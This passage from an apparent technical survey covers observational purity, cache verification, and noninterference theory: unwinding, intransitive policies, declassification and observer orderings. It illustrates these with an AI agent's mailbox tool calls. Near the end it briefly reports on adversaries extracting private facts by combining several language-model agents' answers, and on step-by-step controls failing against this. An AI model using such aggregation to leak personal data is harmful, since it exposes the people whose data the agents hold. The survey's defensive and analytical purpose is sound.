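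The usual rules are too strict for caches, however. They allow an assignment `y := E` only if `y` is secret or `E` is open. Returning `t[x]` copies a secret expression into an open result, so the checker rejects `f`, and Barnett and colleagues report that all their examples fail in this way. They add a rule that accepts

```
assert E = E'; y := E
```

whenever `E'` is open. For the cache, the last lines of `f` become

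```
assert t[x] = expensive(x)
return t[x]
```

The rule is sound because the open expression `E'` has the same value in any two runs that agree on all open data. If both assertions hold, `y` receives that value in both runs. If one assertion fails, that run has no outcome, so there is no pair of results to compare. The programmer must still prove that the assertion always holds, which follows from the class invariant. This proof concerns a single state rather than a relation between two.

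The checker rejects `leak` unless the programmer can find an open expression that always equals the number of entries in the table, which is unlikely. Barnett and colleagues also consider a method that reveals the cache without returning any of its contents:

```
    problem(x):
        if t has an entry for x: throw an exception
        else: return f(x)
```

Whenever `problem(3)` returns a value, it returns the correct 9, so the method satisfies its specification about results. But if `assert f(3) = 9` comes first, the table already contains the entry and `problem(3)` throws an exception, where it would otherwise have returned 9. The checker treats exceptions, like return values, as open outputs. It therefore rejects `problem`, because a secret condition determines whether the method returns or throws.

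### Purity labels for Java

Every Java class has a method `equals`, which tests whether two objects count as equal, and specifications of collections need to call it. In JML, a class inherits the specifications of the classes it extends. Labelling `equals` as pure in `Object`, the class that all others extend, therefore requires every version of the method to be pure, but some versions keep caches.

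*Extensions of the theory of observational purity and a practical design* (Cok and Leavens, 2008) proposes two further labels to solve this problem. A method labelled `query` may change hidden fields as long as its result does not depend on them. Fields labelled `secret` make up the hidden state, and a method labelled `secret` may expose that state.

In Cok and Leavens's example, `getValue()` caches a number and `isCached()` returns whether it has done so. Earlier theory would forbid `isCached()` for the same reason it forbids `leak`. Cok and Leavens allow it but protect purity by labeling it `secret`, so that ordinary code may not call it.

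Their boundary is a named group of fields instead of a whole class, and each object usually has its own group. This lets a list's `equals` method use its elements' `equals` methods in assertions, as long as the list is not an element of itself.

Cok and Leavens also criticise the earlier definitions for not explicitly requiring a method's result to be independent of the hidden state. Naumann's definitions omit this requirement, and Barnett and colleagues only imply it through the simulation relation. More seriously, a theory that considers only runs where every assertion succeeds cannot rule out that one assertion's side effects cause a later one to fail. JML's run-time checker throws an exception when an assertion fails, and a program can catch the exception and continue.

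The design creates a problem for code that uses a cache indirectly. JML methods normally declare which fields they may change. A method that calls `equals` would have to declare the hidden fields of `equals`, and so would all its callers. Cok and Leavens consider leaving such fields out of the declarations, but then the code that manages a cache has to assume that any method call may have changed the cache.

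They implemented the design in OpenJML, a tool that checks Java programs against JML specifications. An old list of its features, OpenJML's *Currently Supported Features*, describes the `pure` label as "too strong to be useful" and points to `secret` and `query`. The current draft of the language definition, Cok, Leavens and Ulbrich's *JML Reference Manual* (2026), still lists those two labels as experimental. It defines four main kinds of purity:

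| Label | May change existing objects | May create objects | May return a new object | May read objects in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pure` | no | yes | yes | yes |
| `spec_pure` | no | yes | no | yes |
| `strictly_pure` | no | no | no | yes |
| `no_state` | no | no | no | no |

The caching method `f` fits none of them, because all four forbid changes to existing objects. OpenJML's tutorial *Pure methods* illustrates the rule with a counter. Labelling the method that increases the count as `pure` produces an error because the method assigns to a field. OpenJML also reports a problem when a specification calls `atMax()`, because the method isn't labelled `pure`, even though it only compares two numbers.

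The column about returning new objects matters because a specification may compare two results. If `p()` creates a new object each time, `p() == p()` can be false even though `p` changes nothing. A method labeled only `pure` may therefore appear in a specification only if nothing in the specification depends on the new object's identity.

Observational purity has proved harder to support. Banerjee, Naumann and Nikouei (2018) wrote in *A Logical Analysis of Framing for Specifications with Pure Method Calls* that a program logic for it in object-based languages was an open problem. They noted that even weak purity had been hard to get right and had fallen out of favour.

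### Caching methods that call themselves

Barnett and colleagues did not cover recursive methods, which call themselves. Proving such a method pure seems circular, because the proof depends on how the method's inner calls behave, and therefore on whether the method is pure. Arora, Komondoor and Ramalingam (2019), in *Checking Observational Purity of Procedures*, built a checker that handles this case. They call a procedure observationally pure if it returns the same value for the same argument, whatever calls came before.

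Their main example computes the factorial $n! = n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times 1$ and remembers its latest result:

```
g = -1;  lastN = 0

factCache(n):
    if n <= 1: return 1
    if g != -1 and n == lastN: return g
    g = n * factCache(n - 1)
    lastN = n
    return g
```

An obvious invariant is that `g` is either −1 or the factorial of `lastN`. To use it, somebody has to recognise that the code computes factorials, and the theorem prover has to know that $n \times (n-1)! = n!$. Arora and colleagues avoid both by introducing a symbol $F$ for whatever function the procedure computes, if it computes one. They replace the inner call with $F(n-1)$ and use the invariant

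$$g = -1 \quad \text{or} \quad g = \textit{lastN} \times F(\textit{lastN} - 1).$$

On the path that uses the cache, $n = \textit{lastN}$, so the procedure returns $n \times F(n-1)$. The path that computes a new result returns the same expression, so the prover needs no facts about factorials.

The checker uses the prover to search for two runs with the same argument and different results, or for a run that breaks the invariant. If neither is possible, the procedure is pure. This avoids the circularity because, if there were any violations, one would come first. The inner calls before it would have behaved like a function, so replacing them with $F$ would have been correct, and the prover would have found the violation.

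Arora and colleagues tested five pure procedures: three versions of factorial, one that computes Fibonacci numbers and one that finds which order of multiplying a series of matrices takes the fewest operations. The prover accepted each in under a second. The checker also rejected several simple impure programs. A more direct method, which requires the prover to find a suitable function $F$, did not scale even to simple examples.

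Arora and colleagues describe their evaluation as mainly a sanity check. They wrote the invariants for these examples by hand, although they give a method that can sometimes generate one. For the matrix program, they ran the checker on only one of two procedures that call each other. The checker is also conservative, so it may reject a pure procedure. The language it checks has no pointers and cannot create objects, which removes many of the difficulties that Barnett and colleagues and Naumann faced.

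### Leaving no trace and giving the same answer

Arora and colleagues' definition concerns a procedure's answers, whereas the removal test concerns the traces it leaves, so a procedure that shares hidden data with others can meet the definition but fail the test. Suppose `tick()` increases a private counter and always returns 0, and `read()` returns the counter. Then `tick` meets the definition, but removing a call to it changes what `read` returns. Constant answers justify removing calls only if every procedure that shares the hidden data also gives constant answers, as in the single-procedure libraries on which Arora and colleagues base their theory.

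Conversely, removing a call to the mailbox tool `count_unread()` makes no difference to the agent or the owner, but the count it returns changes after `read_message(7)`.

Bao and Rompf (2025), in *Type, Ability, and Effect Systems*, combine both requirements in one definition. A piece of code $t$ is observationally pure if, for every context $C$,

$$\texttt{let } x = t \texttt{ in } C[x] \quad \text{and} \quad C[t]$$

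behave the same. On the left, the program runs $t$ once and reuses the answer. On the right, it runs $t$ wherever the context calls for it, which may be never or many times. Let $t$ be `count_unread()`, and let the context first call `read_message(7)` and then return whatever is in the gap. The left side gives 3 and the right side gives 2, so `count_unread()` is impure by this definition. It is still safe to remove from an assertion.

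Code that never finishes is also impure, because a context that never runs the code in its gap finishes only on the right. Code that creates a memory cell and returns it is impure too. If a program creates one cell containing 0, adds 1 to it and reads it, the result is 1. If the program instead creates a new cell each time the code is mentioned, it adds 1 to one cell and reads another, so the result is 0. A private cell, like the one for an intermediate sum in the previous section, does not make code impure.

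A label on a tool call may therefore need to specify which of these properties the call has. Skipping a call whose answer nobody uses requires only that the call have no effect callers can detect. Reusing an old answer also requires that a new call would return the same answer.

### Time, memory and threads

All these definitions assume an observer who sees only what the programming language lets a program compute. Barnett and colleagues explicitly ignore memory use and power consumption, and they reason as if memory and integers were unbounded. In practice, objects left over from an assertion can fill memory and crash the program.

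They also ignore time, even though the purpose of a cache is to save it. A caller with a clock can notice that `f(3)` returns faster than an uncached call would and infer that somebody has already called `f(3)`.

The JML manual likewise treats running out of memory as outside its scope. It warns about identity hash codes, numbers that Java assigns to objects, which may depend on an object's address or on which other objects the program has created. A program that uses them can therefore behave differently after an assertion creates and discards a few objects.

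Barnett and colleagues give the example of a method that writes to a log file, which is observationally pure as long as the rest of the program does not read the file. By that standard, `peek_message(7)` is pure for the agent, because the mail provider that reads the access log is not part of the program.

The purity proofs for caches assume that calls do not overlap. In `factCache(5)`, the inner call leaves `lastN` at 4 and `g` at 24. The procedure then sets `g` to 120 before setting `lastN` to 5. If a second thread calls `factCache(4)` between these two steps, the call returns 120 instead of 24 because `lastN` is still 4. If a program runs such calls in parallel, Arora and colleagues therefore require it to read and update the hidden variables in a single uninterruptible step.

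## Noninterference: when one party's actions never affect what another sees

Observational purity involves one observer, the code outside a class, but a shared computer has many, and each of them also acts on the system. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference to state who may affect whom in such a system. One group of users, with a certain set of commands, does not interfere with another group if nothing the first group does with those commands affects what the second group can see.

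Earlier work had mostly described security through rules for who may read or write each file. Goguen and Meseguer separated the policy, which is a list of noninterference assertions, from the system that must satisfy it. For military secrets, the policy is that users cleared for a given level or above do not interfere with users cleared only for lower levels. Another policy might be that commands for changing permissions have no effect unless the security officer issues them.

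### Deleting one party's actions

*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) models a system as a set of states with a starting state $s_0$, a set of actions, a set of outputs and two functions. The function $\text{step}(s, a)$ gives the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$, and $\text{output}(s, a)$ gives the output that $a$ returns in $s$. For a sequence of actions $\alpha$, $\text{run}(s, \alpha)$ is the state the system reaches from $s$ by performing the actions in order.

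Every action $a$ belongs to a domain, $\text{dom}(a)$, which stands for the party that performs it. The policy is a relation $\rightsquigarrow$ between domains. If $u \rightsquigarrow v$, the actions of $u$ may affect what $v$ sees, and if $u \not\rightsquigarrow v$, they must not. Every domain may affect itself.

The function $\text{purge}(\alpha, v)$ deletes from $\alpha$ every action whose domain must not affect $v$. A system is secure for the policy if, for every sequence $\alpha$ and every action $b$,

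$$\text{output}(\text{run}(s_0, \alpha), b) = \text{output}(\text{run}(s_0, \text{purge}(\alpha, \text{dom}(b))), b).$$

Rushby reads this security equation as an experiment. The system starts in $s_0$ and performs $\alpha$, then the observer performs $b$ and looks at the output. A second run also starts in $s_0$ but omits the actions in $\alpha$ that must not affect the observer, who again performs $b$ and looks at the output. If the two outputs differ for any choice of $\alpha$ and $b$, the omitted actions have interfered with the observer.

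To run the experiment on the mailbox, we put the call under test in its own domain, Call, and use a policy whose only prohibition is Call $\not\rightsquigarrow$ Owner. The owner's action `view` returns the number of unread messages. If $\alpha$ is `peek_message(7)`, `view` returns 3 both before and after purging deletes the call, so the equation holds. If $\alpha$ is `read_message(7)`, `view` returns 2 with the call and 3 without it, so the equation fails. If the observer is instead the provider, whose action returns the number of log lines, the equation fails for both calls, because the log has 42 lines with either call and 41 without it.

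This equation is equivalent to the template from the first section, $O(h\,c\,k) = O(h\,k)$, although the template deletes one occurrence of the call and purging deletes all of them. If the template holds, deleting the occurrences one at a time never changes what the owner sees. Conversely, if the equation holds, the owner's outputs after $h\,c\,k$ and $h\,k$ must match, because purging turns both into the same sequence. The template also compares the owner's earlier outputs, but this adds no further requirement, because each earlier output is the last output of some shorter history.

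Noninterference covers only what the model counts as an output. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output function covers all the information the system gives its users, and they leave out whatever users learn by other routes. As with purity, a proof of noninterference therefore doesn't cover response times unless the model includes them.

### Checking one action at a time

The security equation covers histories of every length. In a later paper, Goguen and Meseguer reduced it to conditions on single actions, a technique called unwinding. In Rushby's version, one chooses for each domain $u$ an equivalence relation $\sim_u$ between states, where $s \sim_u t$ is meant to say that $s$ and $t$ look the same to $u$. The relations must satisfy three conditions:

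- **Output consistency:** if $s \sim_{\text{dom}(b)} t$, then $\text{output}(s, b) = \text{output}(t, b)$.
- **Step consistency:** if $s \sim_u t$, then $\text{step}(s, a) \sim_u \text{step}(t, a)$ for every action $a$.
- **Local respect:** if $\text{dom}(a) \not\rightsquigarrow u$, then $s \sim_u \text{step}(s, a)$.

The unwinding theorem says that a system with such relations is secure. The proof shows by induction on the length of $\alpha$ that

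$$s \sim_u t \quad \text{implies} \quad \text{run}(s, \alpha) \sim_u \text{run}(t, \text{purge}(\alpha, u)).$$

If $\alpha$ is empty, there is nothing to prove. Now suppose the claim holds for $\alpha$, and add an action $a$ to the front. If the policy lets $a$ affect $u$, both runs include $a$, and step consistency keeps the two states related. If the policy forbids this, only the unpurged run includes $a$. Local respect gives $s \sim_u \text{step}(s, a)$, and $s \sim_u t$, so $\text{step}(s, a) \sim_u t$. In both cases, the claim for $\alpha$ covers the remaining actions. Starting both runs from $s_0$ and applying output consistency at the end gives the security equation.

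The hard part is choosing the relation. For `peek_message(7)` and the owner, relating any two states with the same unread count satisfies output consistency and local respect, but not step consistency. The count is all that `view` returns, but later actions can depend on which messages are unread. Suppose messages 7, 8 and 9 are unread in one state and messages 4, 5 and 6 in the other. Both counts are 3, but if the agent calls `read_message(7)`, which this policy allows, they become 2 and 3.

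We can solve the problem by relating two states whenever they have the same set of unread messages. Equal sets have equal counts, which gives output consistency. `read_message(7)` removes message 7 from both sets if it is there, so equal sets stay equal. `peek_message(7)` changes only the log, so local respect holds. This proves that `peek_message(7)` is side-effect-free for the owner in every history.

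The relation based on counts could not prove `peek_message(7)` safe, but that does not mean the call was unsafe. Rushby proves that a suitable relation exists for every secure system. It relates two reachable states if every further sequence of actions, followed by any action of $u$, gives $u$ the same output in both. This is observational equivalence again, with sequences of actions in place of contexts. It is seldom convenient to start with, because checking it directly again means examining every future sequence of actions.

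The unwinding conditions closely match those for observational purity:

| Noninterference | Observational purity | `peek_message(7)` and the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Output consistency | Related heaps look the same from outside, and methods return matching values on them | Equal sets of unread messages have equal counts |
| Local respect | The heap after the call is related to the heap before it | The call leaves the set unchanged |
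| Step consistency | Methods take related heaps to related heaps | Later actions change equal sets in the same way |

Local respect makes the call invisible when it happens, and step consistency keeps it invisible afterwards. The relation used for a caching class excludes heaps with wrong entries in the cache, whereas Rushby's relation covers every state. One can treat the cache in Rushby's way by counting only reachable states as states of the system. Every action in Rushby's model also finishes, whereas the purity proofs ignored runs that do not.

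### Deleted actions and varied secrets

As a property of data, "noninterference" means that changing only a program's secret inputs never changes its public results. The leak checkers that can also test a cache for purity rely on this definition. In *Declassification*, a survey of ways to release secrets deliberately, Sabelfeld and Sands note that research on programming languages usually protects secret data in this sense, whereas research on systems of events usually protects the fact that a secret event occurred.

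In the mailbox example, let the text of message 7 be the secret. Changing the text does not change the number of lines in the provider's log, but deleting the call `peek_message(7)` does. An observer who counts log lines can therefore detect the call but learns nothing about the text. For the agent, deleting the call changes none of the agent's other outputs, but changing the text changes the answer. A call can therefore be side-effect-free for the agent even though it gives the agent confidential mail.

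The version with deleted actions has another gap, because it protects only the system's inputs. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* describes a system that turns a public number into a secret cryptographic key. If a public channel were added that repeated every key, the system would still satisfy noninterference, because there is no secret input to delete.

Both versions can express confidentiality or integrity. Confidentiality requires that secrets do not flow to public places, and integrity requires that untrusted data do not corrupt trusted data. *Formalization of security* (Barthe, 2026) treats both as instances of noninterference. The mathematics is the same, and only the reason for the prohibition differs. Call $\not\rightsquigarrow$ Owner protects integrity if its purpose is to let the owner rely on bold type to find new mail, and confidentiality if its purpose is to keep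 the owner from learning that an investigator has been reading the mail.

### Programs that hang

Tools that check programs for leaks often enforce a weaker guarantee, termination-insensitive noninterference. In its simplest form, it requires that any two runs that start with the same public data, and both finish, end with the same public data. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, give this example of a program that passes:

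```
if secret == 0: loop forever
public = 0
```

Anyone who sees the program finish learns that the secret is not 0. Researchers often defended the weaker guarantee on the ground that such programs leak very little in a single run. This defence fails when a program produces output while it is still running:

```
for i = 0 to largest_number:
    output i
    if i == secret: loop forever
```

The last number to appear is the secret. Askarov and colleagues point out that established checkers such as Jif and FlowCaml accept programs like this, because the branch that depends on the secret neither outputs nor assigns anything.

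Askarov and colleagues therefore define a version of noninterference for programs with output. The observer may learn something from the appearance of another output, but nothing from its value. They prove that a program satisfying this definition can do little better than try the possible secrets one after another. It cannot reliably reveal a secret in time that grows polynomially with the secret's length. This protects a long random key, but the loop above would reveal a four-digit PIN after at most 10,000 outputs.

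The stronger guarantee is harder to enforce. Either somebody has to prove that the relevant loops finish, or the checker has to forbid loops whose length depends on a secret. Bay and Askarov's *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification* explains that untrusted code needs the strong guarantee because its author may deliberately leak secrets through hangs, while the weak one may be good enough for trusted code. The paper addresses systems that mix the two kinds of code, which had no suitable middle option. An agent's tools often mix them too, and an agent that gives up on a call after a minute can observe that the call hung.

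### Chance and unspecified choices

Rushby's equation applies only when the starting state and the history determine every output. If the server makes random choices, the same history can give different outputs, so there is no single pair of outputs to compare.

Generalized noninterference replaces the equation with a condition on which runs are possible. In the formulation in *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009), for any two runs, the system must also have a run that combines the secret inputs of one with everything the public observer sees in the other. The observer therefore can't rule out any sequence of secret inputs that the system allows.

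A system that satisfies generalized noninterference can still reveal a good deal. Suppose the inbox page shows a green dot with probability 0.9 if the agent has peeked and 0.1 if it has not. The dot may or may not appear in either case, so generalized noninterference holds. But an owner who initially thinks a peek is as likely as not, and then sees the dot, should now be 90% confident that the agent peeked.

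A probabilistic version also compares how likely the outputs are. McLean considers the condition

$$p(L_t \mid H, L) = p(L_t \mid L),$$

where $L_t$ is the public part of the state at time $t$, and $H$ and $L$ are the secret and public histories before $t$. Once the observer knows the public history, the secret history must not change the probability of anything public. The green dot fails this test. Exact equality is often too much to ask, and Sabelfeld and Sands describe an approximate version that accepts a system if an attacker's chance of distinguishing between secrets stays below some small constant.

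Statistical tests can mistake a correlation for a leak. In McLean's example, a system copies every value from a public user to a secret audit file before writing it to a public file. The audit file therefore predicts what the public file will contain next, but has no influence on it. Taking the whole public history into account may remove this correlation, but McLean does not claim that it works for every system. Purging avoids the mistake because it tests influence directly, by rerunning the system without the action.

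### A property of sets of runs

Suppose an audit record shows that the agent made a call and that the owner then saw three unread messages. The call may have had no effect, or it may have marked a fourth message as read. The record fits both explanations, and deciding between them requires knowing what the owner would have seen in a run without the call.

A trace is the sequence of states in one run, and a trace property is a set of acceptable traces. "The program never writes to the network after reading a file" is a trace property because you can judge each run by itself. Noninterference is not a trace property, because whether a run is acceptable depends on the system's other runs. It is a more general kind of property, which Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, each of which is the complete behaviour of one acceptable system.

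A monitor therefore cannot establish noninterference by watching a single run. For a deterministic system, two runs are enough to refute it, as with the two unread counts for `read_message(7)`. Programmers can therefore express noninterference of data as an ordinary assertion. They join the program to a copy of itself with renamed variables, start both copies with equal public values and arbitrary secrets, and prove that the public values are equal at the end. This construction, called self-composition, lets them use proof tools designed for single runs.

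Generalized noninterference is harder to refute by testing because it requires that a certain combined run be possible. A tester who never sees that run cannot conclude that it is impossible, since it might appear in the next test.

Hyperproperties can also fail when programmers turn a specification into working code. A specification often leaves choices open, and an implementation settles them, so it has only some of the runs that the specification allows. This step, called refinement, preserves every trace property, but Clarkson and Schneider show how it can violate security. For example, a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit satisfies the policy that the possible outputs do not depend on the secret. It can be refined into a system that always outputs the secret bit, which violates the policy.

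The same could happen to the mailbox. Suppose the specification allows the server to list messages in any order. A call to `peek_message(7)` then doesn't change which orders are possible. If a programmer puts the most recently fetched message first, the server still follows the specification, but the owner can now see which message the agent fetched. A proof of noninterference for the specification would not cover this server.

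One remedy is observational determinism, which requires that any two runs that start out looking the same to the observer continue to look the same. Refinement preserves this property because every pair of runs in the implementation is also a pair in the specification. However, observational determinism also forbids harmless visible randomness, such as a shuffled list that has nothing to do with any secret. Goguen and Meseguer's original definition also avoids the problem because it applies to deterministic systems, which have no choices left for refinement to resolve.

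### Flow through an intermediary

Suppose the provider has an action, `report`, that publishes the current number of log lines on the owner's inbox page. If the agent calls `peek_message(7)` and the provider then runs `report`, the owner sees 42 instead of the 41 they would see without the call. The security equation fails, even though the call changed only the log. The prohibition Call $\not\rightsquigarrow$ Owner rules out every route from the call to the owner, including routes through a third party.

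Some policies allow information to flow only along particular routes. Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts network traffic. Messages arrive at its Red side and leave from its Black side. Their contents must pass through an encryption unit, while their headers go through a bypass so that the network can read the addresses. Red must therefore affect Black, but only through the encryption unit or the bypass. Such a policy is intransitive, because Red may affect the encryption unit and the encryption unit may affect Black, but Red must not affect Black directly. No working device could satisfy the ordinary noninterference equation, which requires Black's output to stay the same when all of Red's actions are deleted.

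According to Rushby, Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt to handle these policies was incorrect, and Haigh and Young gave the first satisfactory definition in the 1980s. Haigh and Young changed which actions purging deletes. Their procedure goes through the history backwards with a list of domains that at first contains only the observer. If an action's domain may affect some domain on the list, the procedure keeps the action and adds its domain to the list. Otherwise it deletes the action.

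In the mailbox example, this purge keeps `peek_message(7)` if a `report` follows it, because the provider may pass on what the log shows. The check then compares 42 with 42, and the system passes. If the `report` comes before the call, the purge deletes the call, and the owner must see the same page with and without the call.

Unwinding also needs a weaker form of step consistency. Two states can look the same to the owner while the log has 41 lines in one and 42 in the other. `report` then makes them look different, so step consistency fails even though the policy permits this flow. Rushby's weaker condition compares only states that look the same to both the observer and the party performing the action, here the provider. What the observer sees next may therefore depend on what the acting party could see. Rushby had this version of the theorem checked by machine, partly because earlier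 attempts had gone wrong.

Van der Meyden (2007), in *A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference*, also reports that Haigh and Young's definition permits information flows that the policy is meant to forbid. Suppose two employees each write a memo, and each employee's manager then tells the director about it. Neither manager sees the other employee's work, so neither knows who wrote first. The purge nevertheless keeps all four actions in their original order, so the definition allows the director to see something that depends on which employee wrote first. Van der Meyden's alternative definitions exclude this case by tracking what each intermediary could have known when it acted. They are stricter than Haigh and Young's definition but more permissive than ordinary purging.

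These properties can be proved for real code. *Verifying Type Soundness for Nontransitive Information Flow Security* (2026) cites a proof of a variant of intransitive noninterference for about 8,830 lines of C in the operating system kernel seL4. Unwinding remains the standard proof technique for such policies, according to *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025).

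Rushby also derives a simpler check from permissions. Suppose the state consists of named storage locations, and a table lists which locations each party may observe and which it may alter. The system is secure for an intransitive policy if the policy lets one party affect another whenever the first can alter a location that the second can observe. `peek_message(7)` passes because it alters only the log, which the owner cannot observe. The table has to be accurate, which requires that a party's outputs and any new values it writes depend only on the locations it may observe.

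### When release is part of the job

Shared resources make an accurate table hard to write. If the log that `peek_message(7)` lengthens eventually fills the disk, the server may have to reject new mail, and the owner will notice. Free disk space is then a location in the state that the call changes and that affects what reaches the inbox, so strictly speaking, the call interferes with the owner. The designer can reserve separate space for the log, or model the disk as unlimited and accept that the proof doesn't cover a full disk.

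A more basic objection is that many systems exist to release some of what they protect, and noninterference rejects them. Sabelfeld and Sands mention a program that publishes the average of a set of secret salaries, and a shop that reveals information once the customer has paid. Noninterference also rejects password checkers, because an attacker learns from even a failed attempt that one guess was wrong.

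The usual response is to permit declassification, the deliberate release of chosen information, and to prove that nothing else escapes. Sabelfeld and Sands sort the policies by what they control: what the program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. Intransitive policies mostly concern where. A policy about what the program may release can use an equivalence relation. To let a program reveal only whether a secret number is odd or even, require that

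$$m \bmod 2 = n \bmod 2 \quad \text{implies} \quad f(m) = f(n),$$

where $f$ gives the public output for each secret. Secrets that differ in this respect may lead to different outputs, and all others must look the same. *Violet* (2026), a logic for proving programs secure, builds a similar idea into termination-insensitive noninterference by comparing two runs only when their deliberately released values agree.

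Controlling what a program releases may not be enough if an attacker can influence the release. A shop might let each purchase reveal at most four digits of a card number, so that its records can identify the card. If the attacker can choose which four, a few purchases reveal the whole number. Policies about who controls the release address this by requiring that an attacker who can interfere with the system learns no more than an attacker who only watches.

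Definitions of permitted release can contain loopholes. Suppose a policy allows a program to publish the encrypted form of a secret $h$. A definition based on equivalence relations compares only secrets with the same encrypted form. If no two secrets share an encrypted form, the definition has no pairs of different secrets to compare, so a program that publishes $h$ itself passes. This happens because the encrypted form mathematically determines the secret, and the definition ignores how hard it would be to compute the secret from it.

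To detect such problems, Sabelfeld and Sands propose four principles for any definition of secure release:

- Rewriting code that contains no release, without changing what it does, should not change whether the program counts as secure.
- A program that releases nothing deliberately should satisfy ordinary noninterference.
- Marking a further release should not make a secure program insecure.
- A permitted release should not hide a different leak.

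They illustrate the last principle with a naive rule that accepts a program if any two runs either look the same to the public or include at least one deliberate release. The rule satisfies the other three principles. But it also accepts a program that publishes every secret it holds, provided every run deliberately releases one harmless number, because the rule then doesn't compare any of the program's runs.

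## Comparing stronger and weaker observers

We know from unwinding that `peek_message(7)` is side-effect-free for the mailbox owner. There may be other observers, such as a colleague whose phone shows only the number of unread messages, or an auditor who reads the log. Comparing what they see with what the owner sees can save us from writing a new proof for each of them.

We can model an observer $P$ as an equivalence relation on the system's reachable states, where $s \sim_P t$ means that no experiment $P$ can run distinguishes $s$ from $t$. Observer $P$ is at least as fine as observer $Q$ if any two states that look the same to $P$ also look the same to $Q$. The owner is finer than the colleague, because two inboxes with the same unread messages also have the same unread count.

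Let $c(s)$ be the state that call $c$ produces from state $s$. The call is side-effect-free for $P$ if $s \sim_P c(s)$ for every $s$. It is then side-effect-free for every coarser observer $Q$ as well:

1. The call is side-effect-free for $P$, so $s \sim_P c(s)$ for every $s$.
2. States that look the same to $P$ look the same to $Q$, so $s \sim_Q c(s)$ for every $s$.

The converse fails: the provider is finer than the owner and does notice `peek_message(7)`.

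Hunt, Sands and Stucki (2022), in *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information*, trace this ordering to a little-known note that Claude Shannon published in 1953. They also give another test for it, by which $P$ is at least as fine as $Q$ exactly when $Q$'s view can be computed from $P$'s. For example, anyone who can see the list of unread messages can count them.

Some observers are not comparable, so a guarantee for one implies nothing about the other. Suppose the auditor sees only the log, and the server does not log the owner's own clicks. Of the two, only the auditor can see `peek_message(7)`, and only the owner can see a message being marked as unread.

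At one extreme is an observer who sees everything, so that $s \sim t$ only if $s = t$. For this observer, only a call that changes nothing is side-effect-free, which rules out any call that a server logs. At the other extreme is an observer who sees nothing, to whom all states look the same. Every call is side-effect-free for this observer, even one that deletes the mailbox. (Papers draw the order both ways up. Hunt and colleagues put the observer who sees everything at the top, whereas Mastroeni and Pasqua (2026), in *Abstract Interpretation-based Verification for Confidentiality*, put it at the bottom.)

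### When observers share what they know

Two observers who share everything they see can distinguish two states only if at least one of them can do so alone. So if $s \sim_P c(s)$ and $s \sim_Q c(s)$, then $P$ and $Q$ together cannot distinguish $s$ from $c(s)$. A call that is side-effect-free for each of them is therefore side-effect-free for the pair.

Observers who share what they see can learn more than either could alone. In an example from Hunt and colleagues, one observer learns whether a colour is primary, which is true of red and blue but not of orange or green, and another learns whether it is blue. If the colour is red, neither can identify it alone, but together they can. Still, whenever the two can tell one colour from another, at least one of them could already do so alone. Testing a call involves only two states, one with the call and one without, so sharing doesn't help observers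 detect a side effect that both would miss alone.

The argument fails if the observers don't know the starting state and compare only probabilities. Suppose the system stores two bits, $a$ and $b$, and sets both to the result of one fair coin toss. The call flips $b$. One observer reads $a$ once, and another reads $b$ once.

| | Without the call | With the call |
|---|---|---|
| Possible values of $a$ and $b$ | 00 or 11 | 01 or 10 |
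| Reader of $a$ | 0 or 1, equally likely | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| Reader of $b$ | 0 or 1, equally likely | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| Both together | always equal | always unequal |

Neither reader can detect the call alone, but together they detect it every time. The proof above does not apply, because it requires each state to look the same before and after the call. The call changes 00 to 01, which the reader of $b$ could see by looking both before and after. The coin hides the change from a reader who looks only once. If observers might share what they see, a probabilistic guarantee therefore has to be proved for them together.

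*On Reductions from Multi-Domain Noninterference to the Two-Level Case* (Woizekowski and van der Meyden, 2016) describes a similar failure in a system that satisfies generalized noninterference for each observer separately. Two observers can combine their views and infer from the parity that a secret user acted at the start. The paper proposes requiring the system to be secure for every division of the parties into possible colluders and protected parties with no permitted flow from the protected parties to the colluders.

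Checking agents one at a time can also miss a leak. Suppose a page shows a mark once either of two agents has used the mailbox. An owner who sees the mark knows that at least one agent used the mailbox, but can't tell whether any particular one did. Some definitions accept this system because they cover only what the owner can deduce about each agent separately. The system fails the removal test because, if the mailbox was used only once, deleting that use removes the mark.

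Teams of language-model agents have the same problem with private data. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tests scenarios in which no single agent's data reveal a private fact about a person, but an adversary can infer it by combining answers from several agents. Agents that tried to anticipate the adversary's aims leaked less but were less useful for legitimate requests. Letting the agents coordinate their responses balanced privacy and usefulness better. According to a survey, *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), controls that check one step at a time are least effective against this kind of leak.

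### Observers who remember

An observer who watches throughout, like the second thread that read `x` between two assignments, can see a program add 1 to a variable and then subtract it again, while an observer who sees only final states sees no change. To compare these two observers, we need relations between whole histories instead of single states. *Abstract interpretation-based approaches to Security* (Mastroeni, 2013) treats when an observer can look as a separate choice, ranging from only at the end to at every step.

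The same can happen in the mailbox if the agent reads message 7 and then restores its unread flag. An owner who opens the inbox later sees no change, but one who already has it open may see the message lose its bold type and then regain it.

How much an observer learns by watching also depends on what it remembers. In *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, Halpern and O'Neill give each party a local state, which contains all the information the party has at that moment. A party considers a situation possible if its local state there would be the same as its current one. It has perfect recall if its local state always encodes the sequence of its earlier local states.

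Halpern and O'Neill define secrecy to mean that the observer can never rule out any possible state of the protected party. This is too strict if the observer has a clock, because the observer can then rule out states that occur only at other times. They therefore also consider a version that covers only the states possible at the current time.

A system can satisfy the weaker version even if a forgetful observer learns a secret. Suppose the observer works out at noon which message the agent will read at one o'clock, but forgets it before then. The observer never knows what the agent is currently doing, so the system passes. Halpern and O'Neill conclude that one should prove secrecy against observers with perfect recall rather than trust observers to forget important facts.

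Askarov and Sabelfeld's *Gradual Release* defines an observer's knowledge as the set of secret values that could have produced the outputs so far. A smaller set means more knowledge. Suppose the secret is which of eight numbered messages the agent read. The set starts as {1, 2, …, 8}. If the server deliberately announces that the message's number is above 4, the set shrinks to {5, 6, 7, 8}.

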